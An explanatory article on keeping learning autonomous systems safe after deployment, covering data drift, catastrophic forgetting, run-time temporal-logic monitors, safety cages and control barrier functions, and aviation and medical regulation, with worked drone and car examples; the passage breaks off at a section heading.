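# Run-time verification, safety cages, licences and warnings for autonomous systems that learn after deployment

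## Why a system that learns must be watched after release

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars are the best-known case, but other systems fly, sail or sort parcels. Many autonomous systems now contain at least one model, a mathematical function whose parameters (often millions of numbers) a computer has adjusted to fit a large set of examples.

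For most products, the main safety work comes before release. Engineers test the design, an authority approves it, and the approval remains valid because the product doesn't change. A system that contains a model may change after release, and even if it doesn't, the conditions around it may. Four tools can be used after release. A monitor checks the system's behaviour as it happens. A safety cage restricts the system to a limited range of states and actions. A licence sets out what the system may do, and an authority can narrow or withdraw it. A warning is a message in which the system reports its own problems. How much these tools can be expected to do depends on what has changed since the tests.

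### Locked, retrained and learning in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical software, distinguished "locked" algorithms from those that keep learning in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Both a look-up table and a very complicated classifier can meet this definition, which does not depend on an algorithm's size or opacity.

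Developers can also retrain a model at intervals. They collect new cases, train a new version away from users, check it and release it. Between releases the model is locked. The FDA separates the stage of learning from the stage of updating because the same input can produce one output before the update and another after it. A model that learns in use changes its parameters while it works, and there may be no pause in which anyone could test the new version. The term "learning system" covers both kinds of model, since each can respond differently to the same input after release.

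Regulated industries have mostly kept their models locked or close to it. When the FDA issued guidance in December 2024 on changes to authorised devices, the trade outlet Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as locked. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a maker alter a model after release in ways agreed beforehand. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed stricter rules for aviation in November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, quotes the agency as ruling out continuous learning during operations in certified environments for now. Learning happens offline, and updates go through a documented change process. Experience from service in these two industries therefore comes mostly from locked or retrained models.

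### A drone in light wind

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed licensing military systems step by step. In their example, a reconnaissance drone receives a target and plans its own flight path. During development, its main weakness proves to be high wind, which pushes it off its path and makes its estimates of its speed relative to the air and the ground inaccurate. These errors lead to collisions near trees, buildings or utility poles. The authority therefore first lets the drone fly only in light wind over flat ground. Later it may allow stronger wind or obstructed terrain, but not both together, and general operations come last.

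"Light wind over flat ground" is the drone's first operational design domain: the specified conditions under which a system is designed to work.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is a change over time that can invalidate earlier test results. A drone's model might estimate ground speed from camera images, the airframe's tilt and the power going to the motors.

The inputs may change. In October, stronger gusts rock the airframe and blur the images, so the model receives combinations of tilt and blur that never occurred in its training flights. The model still produces a speed for each of these inputs, which engineers call out-of-distribution.

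The relationship between inputs and correct answers may change instead. In November the ground crew fits a bulkier camera pod. The pod adds drag, so a tilt that used to correspond to 12 metres per second now corresponds to 10. This change is harder to detect than the gusts because every reading stays within its usual range.

The system itself may also change. In December the developers retrain the model on flights from a windy coast. The new version handles gusts well but performs worse in calm air, where the old one was reliable.

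Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that a shift in the data may leave a system safe for the moment but spoil the calibration behind one of its alarm thresholds. The reason for believing the earlier result is then gone.

The December failure is known as catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have written about since 1989. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives the standard account: a model that trains on one task after another tends to overwrite its internal representations of the earlier ones. To counter this, developers can mix old examples into the new training data, penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, or add capacity for the new task. These methods have not eliminated the problem. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues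 (2026) cite reports of it in image classification, large language models and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward.

A system that keeps learning can lose an old skill very quickly. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) followed language models with 8 billion parameters that had learned one task and were now training on another. Their score on the old task fell to zero by the eighth training step with ordinary supervised training, and by the sixth with a reinforcement-learning method. When the prompt included the correct cue for the old skill, the models still scored about 55% and 37%, respectively, at step 126. Much of the skill remained, but prompts without the cue no longer elicited it. Slower training did not help much. In a comparison of five learning rates, the best checkpoint of each run scored either above 73% on the new task and zero on the old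 one, or 79% on the old task and zero on the new.

Palit and colleagues studied why a model can seem to lose a skill it still has. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people only. When the new answers resembled those of just one old set, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on the old facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start.

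Their explanation uses a much smaller network. The internal codes for different facts share a common component of strength α. Training on new facts therefore pushes the internal representation h of every old fact in the same direction, at a rate of roughly

dh/dt = −αδ,

where δ is the average error signal from the new facts. This common push hides the old facts while leaving them in nearly the same positions relative to one another. Once the network has learned the new facts, a normalisation step, which rescales each representation to a fixed size, causes further training to undo the push. Smaller changes to individual facts pile up meanwhile, and those are the lasting damage.

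For anyone who tests an updated system, the awkward part is timing. A test during the collapse would condemn a model whose skill is about to return, while a test during the recovery could pass one that has begun to lose it for good. A test of the new skill alone would reveal neither. (Both experiments used language models, and a flight controller may well forget on a different schedule.)

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

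The usual first argument is that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all before release. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, count the colour images that a drone's camera could deliver at a modest 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel can take 16,777,216 colours, so there are 16,777,216 raised to the power 65,536 possible images, a number with more than 470,000 digits. The camera is also only one of the drone's inputs.

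This argument alone proves less than it seems to. Nearly all of those images are meaningless static, and testers can learn about a product without trying every input. A good sample of flights can support a sound estimate of how often the drone will fail, provided that future flights resemble the sample. As Ellis and colleagues note, accuracy on a test set depends on the same assumption. October's gusts and November's camera pod both break it.

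The second argument is stronger and applies only to learning systems. After an update, the system in flight is no longer the one that was tested. Tate and colleagues conclude that adaptation after release makes it impossible to test the final system exhaustively, and that the test phase may never end. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of expert workshops, reach a similar view about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design obeys its rules. A proof made at design time relies on knowledge about the system and its surroundings, and in a learning system that knowledge changes during operation. They want engineers to verify the system provisionally and then keep checking the proof's assumptions.

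EASA proposes to forbid learning after release. This would remove one source of drift, or at least confine it to updates that someone has checked, but it would not prevent drift caused by the weather or the camera pod. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how a system's operators will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. Even a locked model needs watching, and a system that learns needs it also because learning can itself cause drift.

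### The four tools on one flight

Put the drone over flat farmland on a calm afternoon, within its licence, flying straight towards a line of trees at the edge of the field. A tailwind of 4 metres per second gets up. The model's estimate of ground speed stays at 10 metres per second while the true figure rises to 14. The error matters because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With braking of 4 metres per second squared, the distance is v²/(2 × 4), which comes to 12.5 metres at the estimated speed and 24.5 metres at the true one. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

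A monitor observes the system and raises an alarm when a condition fails, but it does not steer. In run-time verification, the monitor checks a formally stated rule against the record of what the system has done so far. The rule here might be that the model's estimate and the speed from satellite positioning never differ by more than 2 metres per second for longer than three seconds. The gap is 4 metres per second, so the alarm goes off after three seconds. The monitor needs something to compare the estimate with because the ground truth, the right answer for the case at hand, is often unknown during operation. Satellite positioning is a decent substitute unless someone jams the signal. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties cannot serve as monitoring rules because they depend on hidden physical states or on the future.

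A safety cage sits between the route planner and the motors, where it can block, change or replace a command. It is meant to keep the drone in the safe set, the states from which it can stay within its safety limits from then on. If the drone can avoid the trees only by braking, it leaves the safe set 24.5 metres from them, so the cage has to act before that point. The cage may then hand over to a backup controller, a simpler, verified program that does little more than brake and hover. But if the cage takes the drone's speed from the same faulty model, it will calculate 12.5 metres and brake far too late. The cage therefore needs its own measurement of speed or a generous allowance for error.

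The licence restricted the drone to flat, open ground, where a wrong speed was less likely to end in a crash. Its wind limit also marks the point at which the drone should turn back, if someone or something is measuring the wind. After landing, the authority can narrow the permission, and the developers can restore an earlier version of the model. Recertification, a fresh round of tests on the changed system, comes before the authority widens the permission again. These steps after landing take days or months, so they cannot stop a drone that is 25 metres from a tree from hitting it.

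The fourth tool is a warning to the operator that the speed estimate has become unreliable. The operator then has to notice the warning, believe it and respond correctly, and the drone covers 70 metres in five seconds. The warning also depends on the system detecting the problem. With the camera pod, every input looked normal, and the model might have reported a wrong speed with full confidence.

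### Four tests of maturity

Whether each tool deserves trust in practice depends on evidence, even if the tool sounds reasonable in a description of a single flight. Four questions work fairly well for sorting that evidence.

1. Is there a precise specification? A monitor can check "a gap of no more than 2 metres per second". It cannot check "fly sensibly". Zheng and colleagues regard the work of turning phrases such as "maintain a safe distance" into exact conditions as a persistent bottleneck.
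2. Is there a guarantee, and are its assumptions realistic? A proof that the cage always stops the drone in time may assume a maximum wind speed or a perfect speed sensor. A threshold that engineers have tuned in tests is useful, but it is not a formal guarantee.
3. Has anyone measured the error rate? Missed failures are half of it. The other half is the availability cost, the share of all cases in which a monitor rejects an output that was correct. If a monitor wrongly rejects 30 good estimates in 1,000 cases, that cost is 3%, and operators may start to ignore it or switch it off.
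4. Is there a service record on systems that learn? Years of good service with locked models answer a different question.

The fourth test is the hardest to pass, partly because the problem is circular. In 2016 Tate and colleagues judged that testing and verification methods were not yet sufficient to support the fielding of autonomous systems that learn. Four years later Topcu and colleagues described certification for autonomous systems as in its infancy at best. They observed that nobody can deploy such systems at scale without assurance, and that assurance stays incomplete without deployment at scale. EASA faced this problem in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Citing limited operational experience, it said it would at first accept machine learning only outside the most critical functions, and would revisit the limit as experience grew. EASA later proposed keeping learning out of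 certified operations, so for now European aviation will gain that experience only with models that do not learn in flight.

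## What a run-time monitor can prove

Before a system is released, model checking explores everything its design could do. This needs an accurate description of the system, which is hard to get for a model with millions of learned parameters. Run-time verification checks only the run in progress. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes it as particularly useful for systems that engineers can observe only from outside. A run-time monitor can answer some questions about a drone's flight with certainty, provided that the rule it checks has the right form and the readings are correct.

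### From a rule to a verdict

An engineer first writes the rule in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with a few added operators for time. G p means that p holds now and at every later moment. F p means that p holds now or at some later moment, and engineers can attach a deadline to it. The rule "if the wind exceeds 10 metres per second, land within 60 seconds" then reads

G (wind > 10 → F[0,60] landed).

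The formula makes explicit some choices that are unclear in the English sentence. In this version, the drone must land after one brief gust, even if the air is calm a second later. An engineer who wants a milder rule has to specify it, for example by requiring the drone to land only if the wind stays above 10 for five seconds.

A program then turns the formula into a monitor, usually a finite-state machine, which has a small set of states, rules for moving between them after each event, and an output for each state. The wind rule needs three states and one clock. In the waiting state, no landing is due. A wind reading above 10 while the drone is airborne starts the clock and moves the machine to the countdown state. A landing within 60 seconds moves it back to waiting. If the clock passes 60, the machine enters the violated state and stays there. One clock is enough even if more gusts arrive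 during the countdown, because a landing that meets the earliest deadline also meets the later ones.

Some monitors rewrite the rule as they go instead. After 30 seconds, "land within 60 seconds" becomes "land within 30 seconds". In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved that this technique gives the right verdicts for rules without time limits, as long as the program that simplifies the rewritten formula is powerful enough. They checked their proofs in Isabelle, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

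The running system now feeds its record of events to the monitor, which outputs a verdict after each event. The verdict is "satisfied" if the rule holds in every possible continuation of the record so far, "violated" if it holds in none, and "undecided" otherwise. Suppose the wind rises above 10 at 20 seconds, so the deadline falls at 80 seconds.

| Time | Event | Landing for this gust | Standing rule |
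|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | wind 8 m/s, airborne | nothing due | undecided |
| 20 s | wind 11 m/s, airborne | undecided | undecided |
| 50 s | wind 9 m/s, airborne | undecided | undecided |
| 70 s, if the drone lands | landed | satisfied | undecided |
| just after 80 s, if it does not | airborne | violated | violated |

A landing at 70 seconds settles the question for this gust, but the standing rule stays undecided because the wind may rise again. A monitor for an "always" rule will therefore normally reach no verdict during a flight, or even a year, without a violation. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a scheme that splits "undecided" into "presumably true", for a prohibition that nothing has yet broken, and "presumably false", for a goal that the system has not yet reached. Neither is a proof, though an operator could easily mistake "presumably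 true" for one.

No later event can change an output of "satisfied" or "violated", so the machine never leaves a state that has either output. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls these trap states.

Many monitors change state only when an event arrives, so they may not register a missed deadline until the next event. If the wind sensor and the landing switch send messages only when something changes, a drone that hovers in steady wind for five minutes sends nothing, and the monitor is still waiting long after the deadline. Bollig gives a similar example and concludes that a real-time monitor may need timeouts, which let it react to the passage of time.

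### Which rules a finite record can settle

A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "never fly below 30 metres". If a run breaks such a rule, it does so within some finite opening stretch, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A single true reading of 28 metres therefore proves that the drone has broken the rule, but no number of good readings can prove that it never will while it remains free to descend.

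"The drone eventually lands" is a claim that something good will happen. A landing proves it at once, but no finite record can disprove it, because a drone that has flown for ten hours may still land in the eleventh. If the claim has a deadline, such as "the drone lands within 60 seconds", a record of those 60 seconds without a landing disproves it.

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) illustrates the value of a deadline with an incident from February 2005. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers, both with known faults, managed the pumping. The one in charge computed the right commands but could not send them, and the backup system stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. A rule that fuel should eventually reach the engines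 would have raised no alarm, because it sets no deadline. Rushby's rule, that the pumps should run at least once an hour, is a safety property that a monitor can check.

For some rules, no finite record can settle whether the rule holds. Bollig lists two standard examples: G F p, which means that p happens infinitely often, and F G p, which means that from some moment on p always holds. Whatever the record contains, one continuation makes the rule true and another makes it false. Every finite record, including the empty one, is therefore an "ugly prefix" for these two formulas, which is the term researchers use for a record from which no verdict can ever follow. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) uses the term alongside "good" prefixes, which prove that a rule is satisfied, and "bad" prefixes, which prove that it is violated.

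F G p matters for learning systems because it is the natural way to state that learning will settle down. No monitor can confirm or refute the claim "From some point on, the speed estimate stays within 2 metres per second of the satellite reading". If the developers replace "from some point on" with "after the first hundred flights", a monitor can refute the claim if the estimate goes outside that limit on flight 101 or later.

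### Margins

A verdict of "violated" comes too late to prevent the violation. For rules about measured quantities, a monitor can also output the margin between the reading and the limit, which researchers call robustness. With an altitude floor of 30 metres, readings of 34, 31 and 28 metres give margins of 4, 1 and −2. The margin of an "always" rule is the smallest in the record, here −2, and the margin of an "eventually" rule is the largest.

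The shrinking margin provides a warning. The drone is losing 3 metres per reading, so at 31 metres a simple projection puts it below the floor at the next reading, and the operator has one interval to act. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from robotics, where the rule is that a gripper must not hold an object. Over four camera frames, the margin fell from 0.082 to 0.035, then to 0.006, and then to −0.019 in the frame where the gripper held the object. In both cases the early warning is a forecast, and the drone at 31 metres might still level off.

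The margin also determines how much measurement error a verdict can tolerate. If the altimeter may be wrong by 2 metres either way, a reading of 34 proves that the drone is above the 30-metre floor, but a reading of 31 does not settle it. Even at a reading of 28, the true altitude could be exactly 30. The drone can also dip below the floor between readings, so a cautious engineer adds the distance it could sink in that time to the required margin. Rules that combine several quantities also require a choice about how to weigh them against each other, since there is no natural way to equate 1 metre of altitude with a given wind speed.

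### Moving part of certification to run time

Certification is a judgement that using a system in a given setting does not carry unacceptable risk. Rushby argued for leaving part of the work until the system is running. He wrote the case for a system as a theorem,

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system S meets the requirement R. Developers can prove the theorem before release. Whether the assumptions hold on a particular day is another matter, and a monitor can check some of them during operation.

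Rushby began with the success of the traditional methods. Accidents seldom happen in conditions that designers anticipated, so attention had turned to conditions they did not anticipate, such as major structural damage in flight. Software that keeps control in those conditions has to adapt, so it cannot be fully tested before release. Rushby also expected broken assumptions to be the main source of software failure. He did not want monitoring to replace the checks before release.

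Rushby would take the rules to monitor from the safety case for the whole aircraft, where engineers set out the hazards and their reasons for thinking them under control. Critical aircraft software generally meets its detailed requirements, so checking those again in flight would achieve little. On the A340 the requirements themselves were faulty, and monitors that checked the low-level requirements would have missed the problem.

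A year earlier, *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) had made a bolder proposal for adaptive systems, whose parts may rearrange themselves or change their behaviour during use. If a computer can check a configuration against the safety requirements, it can do so once the configuration is known. The check then needs to cover only that configuration, and only the states that the system can reach from its current one. Only automated calculations, not human judgement, can move to run time in this way. Each component would also have to publish a description of its behaviour, and engineers would have to verify at design time that the description is consistent with what the component does.

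Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, considered the proposal for factory robots that learn a task by watching a person do it. An international specification, then forthcoming, required experts to assess the hazards of each finished task before the robot went into use. This requirement is hard to reconcile with letting a worker teach the robot a new task on the spot. Assessing the person's demonstration instead would not be enough. In one experiment they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but its hand moved quite differently from the person's because its grip and hand structure were different.

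In a position paper, Eder and colleagues suggested generating a safety monitor for each new task, or restricting learning to safe results. They also pointed to speed and separation monitoring, which tracks how close people are to the robot. A minimum distance is a useful rule because it can stay the same whatever the robot has learned. The paper leaves open how to build such a system.

Just-in-time certification gives a weaker guarantee than its name suggests, because a monitor covers only the run in progress, while a proof completed before release covers every run that meets its assumptions. The monitor may also prove a violation only when it is too late to prevent one, unless a safety cage acts first.

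### A fixed rule and a changing model

The main advantage of run-time verification for a learning system is that retraining leaves the monitor intact. In the classical construction Bollig describes, the monitor is built without any assumptions about the system, so it allows for every possible sequence of events. A verdict of "violated" for the 30-metre floor is therefore as sound after the drone's December update as before, though the retrained drone may break the rule more often.

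Engineers lose this advantage if they build knowledge of the system into the monitor to get verdicts sooner. Bollig describes a system in which one event rules out any later error, so a monitor can output "satisfied" as soon as that event appears. Suppose the drone's old route planner never sent it into a no-fly zone after switching to return mode. A monitor that relied on this would clear the flight as soon as the planner switched. But the retrained planner may take a shortcut through the zone, which would make the supposedly permanent verdict false.

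Getting the right information into the record is harder. Instruments measure altitude and wind. The rule "never fly within 5 metres of a person" is just as simple in form, but it requires the person's position, which on the drone would come from a learned camera model. Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them, whereas a camera delivers pixels. Nobody has a formula that identifies pedestrians from pixels in all clothing and lighting. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, give the impossibility of programming certain functions as one of the two reasons for using machine learning in critical systems. They think learned models are unlikely to reach the ultra-high reliability that conventional software can, partly because the specification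 is missing.

The monitor therefore inherits the camera model's errors. If the model misses a person in the drone's path, the record contains no person, so the rule has nothing to apply to and the monitor raises no alarm before or after the collision. Zheng and colleagues describe the same failure with a pedestrian missing from a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in view and their relations. Anything computed from that list can be formally correct but still wrong about the street. An update can also change which people the model misses without any change to the rule or the monitor.

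### Making the record more trustworthy

Engineers can measure the same quantity with independent sensors. In Rushby's 2007 scheme, each sensor reports an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working correctly. With 2f + 1 sensors, of which at most f are faulty, a program can combine the intervals into one that is certain to contain the true value. For example, a camera model might put a drone's ground speed between 9 and 11 metres per second, satellite positioning between 13 and 15, and radar between 13.5 and 14.5. If at most one of the three is faulty, the true speed lies where at least two intervals overlap, between 13.5 and 14.5, regardless of how much confidence the camera model assigned to its estimate.

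The guarantee holds only if the number of faulty sensors stays within the assumed limit. In August 2005, a unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot of a Boeing 777 restarted in flight near Perth, Australia. The restart procedure assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. The autopilot responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made several wild excursions. According to Rushby, no monitor could have checked the assumption directly, because it is not always feasible to detect which components are faulty. The same mistake is easy to make with learned sensors, because two cameras that run copies of the same model are likely to miss the same person.

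Consistency checks can work with a single sensor. A rule might state that a person tracked at 15 metres must not vanish in the next frame or cross the field at 40 metres per second. A monitor can prove that such a rule has been broken. It can therefore detect a flickering detection, but not a person whom the model never detected. Zheng and colleagues list consistency over time as a property that a perception component could guarantee, and consistency across several sensors as a problem that still needs a theory.

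The main recommendation is an explicit interface between the learned parts and the rule-based parts. When the camera model labels something a "pedestrian", it would also send the position, the uncertainty, the evidence for the label and the conditions under which it is reliable. A contract would list the model's operating assumptions, perhaps daylight and a clean lens, and the requirements its output should meet when they hold. If an assumption fails, the output should be "unknown" rather than an empty field. Monitors can have similar verdicts. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds several for a monitor that cannot observe everything, including one for cases where no continuation of the run can now satisfy or violate the rule.

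Contracts would also reduce the work after an update. If engineers can show that the new camera model meets the old contract, they don't have to verify the whole drone again. But Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and a contract with a learned model usually has to be statistical. Tests may support a claim such as "within half a metre in 99 cases out of 100", but they can't guarantee that accuracy in a particular frame, such as one in which someone steps out from behind a tree.

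Kapoor and colleagues wrote rules directly over a network's internal representation of images. An encoder, a network already trained on many images, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference pictures, and "near the obstacle" then means that the current embedding is within a set distance of the reference embedding. Temporal logic rules can use this condition as usual.

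In a simple simulated navigation task, these rules agreed with rules about the true positions more than 96% of the time. For the rule about reaching a goal, a more cautious threshold raised the share of true events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robots, the monitor tracked the order of the steps correctly in four of five episodes and failed in the fifth, where the encoder produced similar outputs for different steps.

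The cautious threshold's statistical guarantee holds only if later data resemble the calibration data, and drift can end that resemblance. The distances also depend on one encoder. If developers retrain it, every rule written over its embeddings may change meaning, so the monitor loses the independence that made the altitude rule attractive.

### What the proof leaves open

Proofs in this field concern the step from a rule and a record to a verdict. Amjad and colleagues have made the logic of that step about as certain as mathematics allows. The proofs don't establish how well the record matches the world, and some faults leave no trace in the record. Bollig describes a system whose faulty and sound runs look identical to the observer, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another, every fault eventually becomes detectable, but there is no limit on how long that may take. November's camera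 pod would be an undetectable fault on a drone with no independent measurement of speed.

A year without a violation proves that the recorded flights kept to the rule, but like any test result, it is a poor guide to future flights once drift has set in.

The formal rule that a monitor checks can be well formed and still omit an exception that the original text contained. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that it was not possible to move from written standards to formal specifications that tools could check. Language models have since made the drafting easier. Zheng and colleagues describe TARGET, a tool that uses them to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result and builds test scenarios from it. They would also let language models propose monitoring rules, subject to independent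 checks.

People make that kind of mistake too. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset when their displays went blank. A built-in check had treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and triggered a reset of the display system. The check applied its rule correctly, but, as Rushby recounts, the roll was real.

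## Safety cages and what they can guarantee

A monitor may confirm a violation too late to prevent it. If its assumptions hold, a safety cage prevents the violation regardless of the learned controller's output.

### Fixed limits

The simplest cage is a limit that never changes, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the learned model. A drone's software might reduce any speed command above 10 metres per second to 10, refuse to take off in strong wind, or turn the drone back at a geofence, a boundary that exists only on a map. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the aviation standard of that name, gives flight time, altitude, speed and area of operation as examples of what a cage can bound.

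A limit can also depend on the situation. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) cap a docking spacecraft's speed at 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.004 metres per second for every metre between it and the other craft. It may approach at 4.3 metres per second from a kilometre away, but at only 0.6 from 100 metres.

Even a geofence requires a model of how the drone moves, because a drone can't stop instantly. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno allow for both the distance the drone travels between two checks and the distance its inertia carries it after the correction. If a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop and is checked every half second, it may travel another 5 metres before the next check, so the cage has to intervene 17.5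 metres from the fence.

### The constraint set and the safe set

The constraint set consists of the states that break no rule at this moment. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate its weakness with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it before it hits the wall.

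The safe set is the part of the constraint set that the system need never leave. Its defining property is forward invariance: once inside, the system stays inside. If x(t) is the state at time t and S is the safe set,

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

Forward invariance depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. If nothing ever applies the brakes, a car moving towards the wall is outside every safe set, however far away it is.

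For the car, the state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. At 100 miles per hour, v is 44.7 metres per second. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/(2 × 8), or about 125 metres, to stop. The function

h = d − v²/16

gives the distance to spare. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative where a crash has become inevitable. At full speed, h is 75 metres when the wall is 200 metres away, and −25 metres when the wall is 100 metres away.

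### Switching to a backup

In the Simplex design, a learned or otherwise unverified controller drives the car until a monitor finds that the controller's next command would take the car out of the safe set. The monitor then switches to a backup controller, which brakes. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. In 2001 Lui Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

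The proof assumes that the car starts in the safe set. If the requested command would keep it there, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the backup acts, and engineers have already shown that the backup keeps the car in the set. The next state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to the step after it. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its command, so it still holds after any amount of retraining. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the method's main attractions, because engineers need not repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes.

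Finding the safe set is the hard part. For a car and a wall it takes one line of algebra, but for an aircraft with dozens of state variables the calculation may be infeasible, or may give a set far smaller than the true one. Many cages therefore use simulation. At each step the software simulates what would happen if the vehicle carried out the requested command and the backup then took over. The cage allows the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system works this way. However, the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

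A switch can also flip back and forth at the edge of the safe set, which wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to latch the backup so that it stays active until a separate release condition holds.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter adjusts the command instead of replacing it. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step: among all the commands that keep the system safe, find the one closest to the request. If u_des is the requested command and u the command that the vehicle will carry out, the filter chooses u to

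minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The physical model, f(x) + g(x)u, gives the rate at which the state changes under command u, and its product with the gradient ∇h is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the constraint lets the distance to spare shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and not at all at the edge. If there is always an available command that satisfies the constraint, h is a control barrier function.

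For the car, u is the acceleration, and α(h) = 0.5h is a workable choice. The constraint then becomes

u ≤ −8 + 4h/v.

The table compares the two designs when the learned controller commands a constant speed of 44.7 metres per second. Each row assumes the car is still at full speed when it reaches the distance listed.

| Distance to wall | Distance to spare (h) | Simplex switch | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
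| 250 m | 125 m | holds speed | holds speed |
| 200 m | 75 m | holds speed | brakes at 1.3 m/s² |
| 150 m | 25 m | holds speed | brakes at 5.8 m/s² |
| 125 m | 0 m | brakes at 8 m/s² | brakes at 8 m/s² |

The filter brakes more gently but starts earlier, at about 214 metres. Hobbs and colleagues also found the filter slightly more conservative when they simulated both designs on a similar problem. A steeper α would make the filter brake later and harder.

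*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) classes most filters, even those that solve a minimisation problem, as all-or-nothing because they change a command only when it fails the safety condition. It notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how a cage should intervene.

### What the guarantee depends on

The number 8 in the car's safe set is a claim about its brakes. Suppose the brakes have worn and now give only 6 metres per second squared. The cage still waits until the wall is 125 metres away, and the car hits it at

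√(44.7² − 2 × 6 × 125) ≈ 22 metres per second,

or about 50 miles per hour. The software has no bug and the proof has no error. The proof just describes a car with better brakes.

Engineers can build the uncertainty into the model. A robust cage requires the safety condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, such as any braking strength between 6 and 8. It would act 167 metres from the wall, early enough for the car with worn brakes to stop. But the range is an assumption too, and the vehicle can drift outside it. If the brakes had worn down to 5, the car would still reach the wall at about 18 metres per second.

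The state estimate matters as much as the physical model. If the speedometer reads 10% low, a cage set for braking at 8 metres per second squared will wait until the car is about 101 metres from the wall, and even a car with perfect brakes will hit it at roughly 19 metres per second. The drone whose cage took its speed from a faulty model failed in the same way.

The cage also has to finish its calculation in time. de Niza and colleagues tested a geofence on a small drone. A person flew it with a game controller, standing in for an unpredictable learned planner. The cage checked each command with a theorem prover, but they never managed to guarantee how long a check would take. They therefore added a second safeguard, verified code that orders the drone to hover just before a deadline passes. When the theorem prover ran late, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence.

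The backup usually has to be simple enough to verify, but Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which a neural network can propose escape routes, because a monitor checks each route before the cage relies on it. If the network fails to find a new safe route, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. The safety proof therefore depends on the monitor and the physical model.

Some cages adjust their own safety margins. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) puts a filter around a fixed cruise-control policy and sets the margin from recent prediction errors. Its tests include changes in the vehicle's mass, which alter how the car responds to the same command. The filter can fall back on emergency braking, but according to the paper, its recorded example does not show that this fallback keeps the car safe.

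Where no proof is available, tests can support a statistical guarantee. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws starting states at random from the conditions of actual use and runs the caged system from each one. If k of N runs fail, the probability that a new run will be safe follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. After 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. This is a much weaker claim than forward invariance. It also covers only the tested policy and starting states from the same distribution, so an update or a change of season can invalidate it.

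### Cages for cars and shields for learners

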